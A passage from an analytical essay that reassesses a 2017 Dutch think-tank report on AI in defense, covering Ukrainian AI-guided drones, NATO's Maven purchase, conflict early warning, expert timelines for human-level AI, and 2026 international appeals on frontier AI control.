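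The value of know-how is harder to estimate. Buying "opportunistically" requires people who can tell a good offer from a bad one, and a ministry probably cannot keep such people if they never build anything. Using the technology well also takes experience. Horowitz gives the example of the Royal Navy, which invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a source of spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies used it as a floating airfield and changed naval warfare. He also cites research by Theo Farrell on the Irish army after independence, which found that armed forces tend to imitate stronger ones even when this does not suit them. A country that buys complete American systems may end up with a smaller copy of the American army, which is close to the opposite of what HCSS wanted.

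Software that advises commanders creates a subtler dependence. Annett and Giordano (2026), writing about American forces in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that such systems determine which data count and which options a commander sees. If an ally bought the same software, a foreign company's choices would help determine what the ally's officers notice.

Building AI weapons at home still leaves a country dependent on foreign suppliers. Ukraine makes most of its own small drones, but it has had to work around a Chinese ban on selling it key drone and microelectronic parts, according to CSIS. Countries that fight alongside the United States also get some benefit from using the same equipment. A country therefore has to choose which kind of dependence to accept, and it can decide separately for each system.

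### Ukraine's cheap drones

Ukraine has supplied the best evidence on what AI weapons cost and how well they work, though it is not a small force provider in the report's sense, because it is fighting a war of survival with a large army.

The most common Ukrainian attack drone is a small quadcopter that a pilot steers through a video link. Russian jamming often cuts the link just before impact, so Ukrainian companies sell a module that keeps the drone on course to its target after the pilot loses contact. The module is a compact chip with software and sometimes a camera. The companies train small models on small datasets so that the software runs on cheap chips, and they borrow heavily from open-source computer vision programs.

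CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Destroying a target often took one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This roughly matches the success rates, which imply an average of five to ten drones per hit without autonomous navigation and fewer than one and a half with it. Taking the middle of each range, a drone with autonomous navigation is the better buy if it costs less than five times as much as one without it. New operators could learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

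This is the kind of value-for-money calculation missing from the HCSS report, and it favors the top-left corner of the report's table, where AI helps existing forces to fight. The numbers should be treated with some caution, though, because they draw on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, who had reason to speak well of the product, and a "hit" meant landing within a reasonable radius of the target. The scale was also small at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about one for every 200 of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argues that AI has not yet transformed the battlefield.

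Use has grown since. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, describes AI guidance for the final approach as widespread among Ukrainian drone units. It mentions Jajcay, a former drone operator who came home disillusioned because jamming defeated so many ordinary drones, and argues that the new guidance has largely solved that problem. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports former Ukrainian defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov's claim that drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes. His figure covers all drones, most of which may have had no AI on board, so it shows how much cheap drones matter in this war but little about the role of AI.

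People have kept a large role. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but operators steered the machines remotely. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, published by the Ukrainian news agency UNN in September 2026, concluded that AI still could not fully replace the operator.

The technology spread quickly to Russia, much as Horowitz had expected of AI with commercial roots. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target that an operator has chosen. On December 2, 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. Ukrainian companies encrypt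 their software to slow copying, since an enemy can reproduce the hardware within weeks.

The report recommended open-source AI to small countries for spotting the early signs of a conflict or finding ways to calm one. The argument was right, but the report did not extend it to weapons, where Ukrainian engineers have since used open-source AI. It would be unfair to blame a 2017 report for not foreseeing the war in Ukraine.

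It is less certain how much of this a country at peace could copy. Ukraine's developers get data and corrections from combat, sometimes within days, and a Dutch company testing drones over a training ground would have neither. Small drones also cannot replace air defense or long-range missiles, which remain expensive, and the advice to buy those from allies still looks sensible.

### NATO buys Maven

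On March 25, 2025, NATO bought an AI command system, Maven Smart System NATO, from the American company Palantir. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a statement by the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), says the system will help headquarters combine intelligence, find targets, plan operations and make decisions faster. The purchase took six months from the first statement of requirements, and the agency calls it one of the quickest in NATO's history. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes the system as the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting.

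A senior officer told Janes (2026) that by March 2026 the system was running at the allied headquarters in Brunssum, in the Netherlands, and that NATO was introducing it at all its operational headquarters. Dutch officers at Brunssum can use some of the most advanced military software in the alliance, though the Netherlands developed none of it.

This is close to what De Spiegeleire and colleagues recommended. It also fits Horowitz's distinction, because battle management is the sort of AI he expected to remain hard for most countries to build. American forces had already tried it out, so NATO could see what it was getting.

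The purchase also shows the risk of depending on an ally's software. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that NATO committed to the American system during disputes over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance. Palantir developed, delivered and installed it. If Palantir or the US government restricted the service, European headquarters would lose a tool they had reorganized their work around. NATO did not disclose the price, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was good value.

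Neither the purchase nor the rollout is evidence that anyone followed the HCSS report. The Dutch had long bought from foreign suppliers. In 2012, the Royal Netherlands Army received a training simulator from the Israeli company Elbit. The simulator used AI to control the behavior of simulated groups, and the report mentions its sale.

### Preventing conflict and strengthening societies

De Spiegeleire and colleagues modeled their proposal for preventing war on what some doctors had begun to call "P4" medicine, meaning predictive, preventive, personalized and participatory. These doctors would use large amounts of data to find out who was at risk of illness and act early. In the same way, software would search data for the causes of a conflict, down to the level of individuals, and then help to "nudge" people away from violence before it began.

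The report's main example was the Redirect Method, developed by Jigsaw, Google's technology incubator. Jigsaw identified the words that people drawn to the Islamic State (ISIS) searched for on Google. It then placed advertisements beside the results, linking to existing videos that might change their minds, such as testimony from former extremists, imams condemning ISIS and secretly filmed scenes of life under its rule. In a pilot of about two months in 2016, more than 300,000 people reached the videos. Searchers clicked on the advertisements three or four times as often as on typical ones, and those who clicked watched the best playlists for more than twice as long as YouTube viewers usually do.

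These are good results for an advertising campaign, but they don't show that anyone gave up the idea of joining ISIS, and some of the 300,000 were presumably students, journalists or just curious. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* says only, at one point, that the method had got some potential fighters "to at least look at" the videos. Elsewhere it suggests that Google was arguably doing better at deradicalization than defense organizations, though it had no common measure for comparing them.

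The companion idea, resilience, is a society's ability to resist being drawn into violence. "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense" argued that defense planners study the "agents of conflict" and neglect the "agents of resilience", the ordinary people and groups who keep a society peaceful. Armed forces respond with force to agents of conflict, who are mostly organized and tightly bound together, but a government could only encourage agents of resilience, who are mostly individuals with weak ties. Under the proposal, AI would track what strengthens or weakens a society, and the armed forces would help a wider network of people reinforce its "immune system", both at home and in unstable countries nearby. The proposal names no working system and consists largely of questions that begin "Can we imagine".

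A small country that invested in prevention would still depend on foreign suppliers. The report advised defense organizations to seek a "privileged relationship" with companies such as Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which held the data and the expertise. It expressed unease about leaving such power in private hands and favored some public oversight, but did not explain how a country the size of the Netherlands would impose it on Google.

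### How accurate are the warnings?

Prevention depends on reliable prediction, and the report had only thin evidence that such prediction works. The most striking example was the CIA's 2016 claim that it could foresee social unrest three to five days ahead. A warning that short might help an embassy secure its building, but it leaves little time to deal with the causes of the unrest.

HCSS later took part in a more open attempt, the Water, Peace and Security partnership, which launched a global early-warning tool in 2019. The tool combines data on water with economic, social and political data to forecast violent conflict in each district up to a year ahead. Its developers reported that the model predicted 86% of coming conflicts. It predicted more than nine in ten of the ongoing conflicts that continued, but only about six in ten new ones, and most of its warnings of new conflicts were false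 alarms.

False alarms are hard to avoid when the event is rare. Suppose that new fighting will break out in 50 of 1,000 peaceful districts. A tool that catches 60% of these will correctly flag 30. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, it adds 95 false alarms, and only about a quarter of its warnings will be right. That may be good enough for an aid agency deciding where to repair wells, since a wrongly flagged district still gets water. It would be a poor basis for sending troops. The problem is worse when predicting which individuals will carry out attacks, because future attackers are far rarer than future conflict zones.

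The record gives some support to the report's claim that AI could help with early warning, and forecasts of this kind cost little compared with a fighter jet. But warnings can prevent a war only if somebody acts on them, and wars that never happen can't be counted. Without evidence that the warnings prevent wars, nobody can say that a euro spent on prevention buys more security than a euro spent on drones.

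### The Dutch army and public consent

De Spiegeleire and colleagues made prior public approval a condition for all this, and they expected the public to approve it more readily than killer drones.

In spring 2020, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, the Dutch army set up the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre. Its staff collected information online about developments in Dutch society, including the activities of citizens and protest groups. There had been no public debate, and the army had no legal basis for gathering such data on people in the Netherlands. The newspaper *NRC* exposed the work in November 2020, and the defense minister, Ank Bijleveld, ordered the unit to stop.

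The unit was a military attempt to understand a society by watching it, which is the first step in both prevention and resilience. It was not a trial of the report's proposals, however, and much of its work was closer to reading social media than to advanced AI. The public reaction gives little reason to think that people mind surveillance less when its purpose is protective. It also supports the report's condition, which the army had not met.

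## Should defense planners prepare for superintelligence?

The bottom-right cell of the report's table covers superintelligence in the defense and security ecosystem. De Spiegeleire and colleagues called this cell "existentially important", but in their seventh recommendation they asked defense ministries only to start thinking about it.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* gives two reasons for discussing superintelligence. First, if intelligence let humans overpower physically stronger species, more intelligent machines might overpower humans. Second, defense ministries plan decades ahead because ships and aircraft stay in service that long, and according to the report, human-level AI will probably arrive within that time.

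The lesson from evolution assumes that the machines would have goals that conflict with ours. The report does not argue for this assumption but relies on "the majority of analysts", who expected major and perhaps existential threats. Its case for planning therefore depends heavily on the dates.

### Tipping point or another winter

AI research had already gone through two collapses, known as AI winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. Each followed a period of great optimism. The report's cyclical hypothesis was that the boom of the 2010s would end the same way. Its tipping-point hypothesis was that AI was nearing a point of no return, after which machine intelligence would increase explosively.

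De Spiegeleire and colleagues favored the tipping point, for four reasons:

1. Money: companies such as Apple, Amazon, Baidu and Google had put AI at the center of their plans, and carmakers and drug companies were investing too.
2. Openness: Google and Facebook were giving away some of their best algorithms, so start-ups everywhere could build on them and development went faster.
3. Data: a growing flood of detailed, real-time data would almost inevitably lead to new insights.
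4. Visible success: for the first time in any AI boom, people could see the results all around them. The authors considered this the most important reason.

These are good reasons to doubt that another winter was coming, but they don't explain why progress would speed up until machines surpassed people. AI could also improve steadily for decades. The report came close to considering this possibility in a list of "wild cards", which included discoveries becoming harder to make and computer chips reaching physical limits. The list also included events that could speed up progress, such as a "Sputnik moment" that set off a race between great powers. The report acknowledged that its authors did not know which of these would happen, or in what order.

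There has been no AI winter since 2017, so the cyclical hypothesis now looks weaker. The argument from openness has held up worst, because the leading American companies now keep their strongest models proprietary and the best models that anyone can download are some months behind.

### What the experts said

The report took its dates from a survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. They defined this as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The groups were participants in a conference on the theory of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The HCSS report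 reproduced these results:

| Group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI theory conference (median) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences (median) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association (median) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors (median) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All groups (median) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| All groups (mean) | 2036 | 2081 | 2183 |

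In their text, De Spiegeleire and colleagues mentioned only the combined medians. The means are much later because a few people gave very distant dates, which raise a mean but hardly affect a median. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thought. But the standard deviation for the 50% date was 153 years, so the experts were far from a consensus.

The combined 50% date of 2040 matches that of the AGI conference group, whose members presumably attended because they thought AGI was achievable. The other three groups gave dates from 2048 to 2050. Müller and Bostrom had warned in their invitation that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody answered, but only 170 of the 549 people they invited did. They also collected the answers before 2014, which was before AlphaGo and much of the visible success that the HCSS report considered its best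 evidence.

All these dates are for human-level AI. According to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the respondents expected superintelligence to follow in less than 30 years and put the chance that it would be bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. De Spiegeleire and colleagues paraphrased "less than 30 years" as "relatively quickly". HCSS went further on its website, writing that many experts put superintelligence "firmly within" the planning horizons of defense organizations. But 30 years after 2040 is 2070, by which time most equipment ordered in 2017 will have been scrapped. The survey supports planning for human-level AI much better than planning for superintelligence.

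The report also cites evidence against relying on such surveys. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions about when AI would arrive. They found that the experts contradicted each other, and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from old predictions that had already failed. De Spiegeleire and colleagues call the record of expert forecasting in general "pretty dismal", but they nevertheless go on to discuss the survey.

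### A ship in service until 2055

One reply is that planners only need to know whether there is a substantial chance that human-level AI will arrive while their equipment is in use, which doesn't require an accurate date. Suppose a frigate enters service in 2025 and retires in 2055. If the probability that human-level AI has arrived rises in a straight line between the survey's combined medians, it is about 17% in 2025 and 67% in 2055, so the chance that it arrives during the ship's service is about 50%. If it has not arrived when the ship enters service, that chance rises to about 60%, because the earlier dates have been ruled out.

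The mean estimates, a 10% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2081, imply a lower probability of about 27% by 2055, which is still high enough for a planner to take seriously.

Both figures come from the kind of forecast that Armstrong and Sotala found unreliable, which weakens this reply. But their finding doesn't show that human-level AI is far away. If nobody can predict the date, nobody can assure the ministry that it won't come before 2055, and a planner who wanted to put the chance near zero would need a separate argument.

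How much evidence planners need depends on the cost of preparing. Paying a few people to study the question costs almost nothing compared with a frigate, and it would be worth doing even if the chance of superintelligence were 5%. Canceling the frigate would need much better evidence. Sensible precautions between these two include leaving space and electrical power for new computers, or deciding at the ship's midlife refit whether it still needs the same crew. This is roughly what the report meant by reviewing how robust the force structure is against general AI.

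It is hard to think of a similar precaution against superintelligence, since better frigates would not help if such a machine were hostile. Useful preparation would be political, as was the report's proposal.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The survey put the chance of human-level AI by 2022 at 10%, so its absence that year was the likely outcome. Progress since then has been fast. In November 2026, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in their field, with the help of AI. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March.

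Some forecasters now predict earlier dates as a result. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, when the frigate would be halfway through its service. The survey's combined median for human-level AI was also 2040, but human-level AI only has to do most jobs as well as a typical person, which is a less demanding standard than full automation.

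Timing is therefore a stronger argument for preparing than it was in 2017. But the new forecasts aren't necessarily reliable, and a predicted date that moves by several years within one year is a poor basis for a construction schedule.

### The proposal that small countries take the lead

De Spiegeleire and colleagues asked whether governments could unite "behind the flag of homo sapiens" to keep AI under control, even while building up their own AI capabilities. They suggested that small and medium-sized powers might be well placed to start such an effort, and that it might offer a new way to talk to China and Russia.

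*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* recommends the Asilomar AI Principles as a starting point and reprints them in an appendix. AI researchers agreed on these 23 principles in January 2017 at a conference in California organized by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Under the principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, there should be no arms race in autonomous weapons, and superintelligence should benefit all of humanity rather than one state or organization. The principles are a reasonable agenda for a first meeting, but they include no inspections or penalties, and the people who agreed on them could not commit any government.

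The report does not explain why small powers would be well placed. Perhaps others would trust them more because they are not trying to win the race. But they have little leverage, since they own neither the leading models nor most of the computers that run them. The report's advice to leave expensive development to larger allies would reduce that leverage further, at least for military AI.

Two Paris Peace Forum staff members supported the opposite approach in the forum's 2025 statement, *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI*. They had signed a call for mid-sized economies to cooperate on advanced AI, alongside a note warning that countries without their own models or hardware would "have to choose between dependence and weakness".

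The Netherlands does have one unusual source of leverage in the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. But the Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's equipment to China under American pressure, so the United States has had a large say in how the Netherlands uses this leverage.

### The summits on military AI

In February 2023 the Dutch government, with South Korea as co-host, held the first summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported its call for responsible military use of AI. The hosts had not invited Russia. The Netherlands, a small country, had got the two leading AI powers to agree on a text, though it was vague and non-binding.

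The United States and China did not continue their support. China declined to support the document from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and neither of the two did.

The Dutch government also started the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, with HCSS as its secretariat. The commission is a group of experts who advise governments, so countries do not sign up to its conclusions. The summits and the commission dealt with how armed forces should use AI, not with controlling superintelligence.

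### Two appeals in 2026

Events in Norway and Finland came closest to what De Spiegeleire and colleagues had imagined. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher warned publicly about the speed of AI development. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded by comparing AI to the arms industry, saying that governments would step in if the heads of three arms companies said they were losing control of their products.

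Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, then launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission were the first to sign, including the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten. They wanted companies to test their most advanced models before release and let independent experts examine them. They also asked United Nations members to consider a new international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. They insisted on human control of AI but did not mention superintelligence or military use.

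The objection about leverage came up immediately. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) quotes the Norwegian professor Morten Goodwin, who said that the appeal had no real power. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the list the day after the appeal's launch.

France organized the next attempt on November 9, 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments and ten companies, and the call remained open to others. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine companies and nine governments, now including Britain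 and Japan. The Netherlands was on both lists.

The signers promised common methods for testing advanced models and faster warnings about serious incidents. The declaration lists "loss of control" as a risk, which is the central worry about superintelligence, though it doesn't use that word or cover military AI. Developers also committed to being able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use.

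US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak.

The Paris Call slightly weakens the objection about leverage. OpenAI and Anthropic signed although their own government did not, so smaller countries can sometimes deal with the companies directly. But those countries cannot enforce the companies' promises on American soil. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministries handled most of this diplomacy. A defense ministry could contribute expertise on verification or cyberattacks, but it would be an odd choice to lead the negotiations.

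### Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The term "super intelligence" is misleading here because an executive order had told federal agencies to use it for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

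Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account included a call for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in the written statements. The leaders signed no text on military use of AI or on human control of AI in general.

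The two great powers started these talks themselves, and no small country took part. Russia, which De Spiegeleire and colleagues had hoped to include, was also absent and signed neither of the 2026 appeals.
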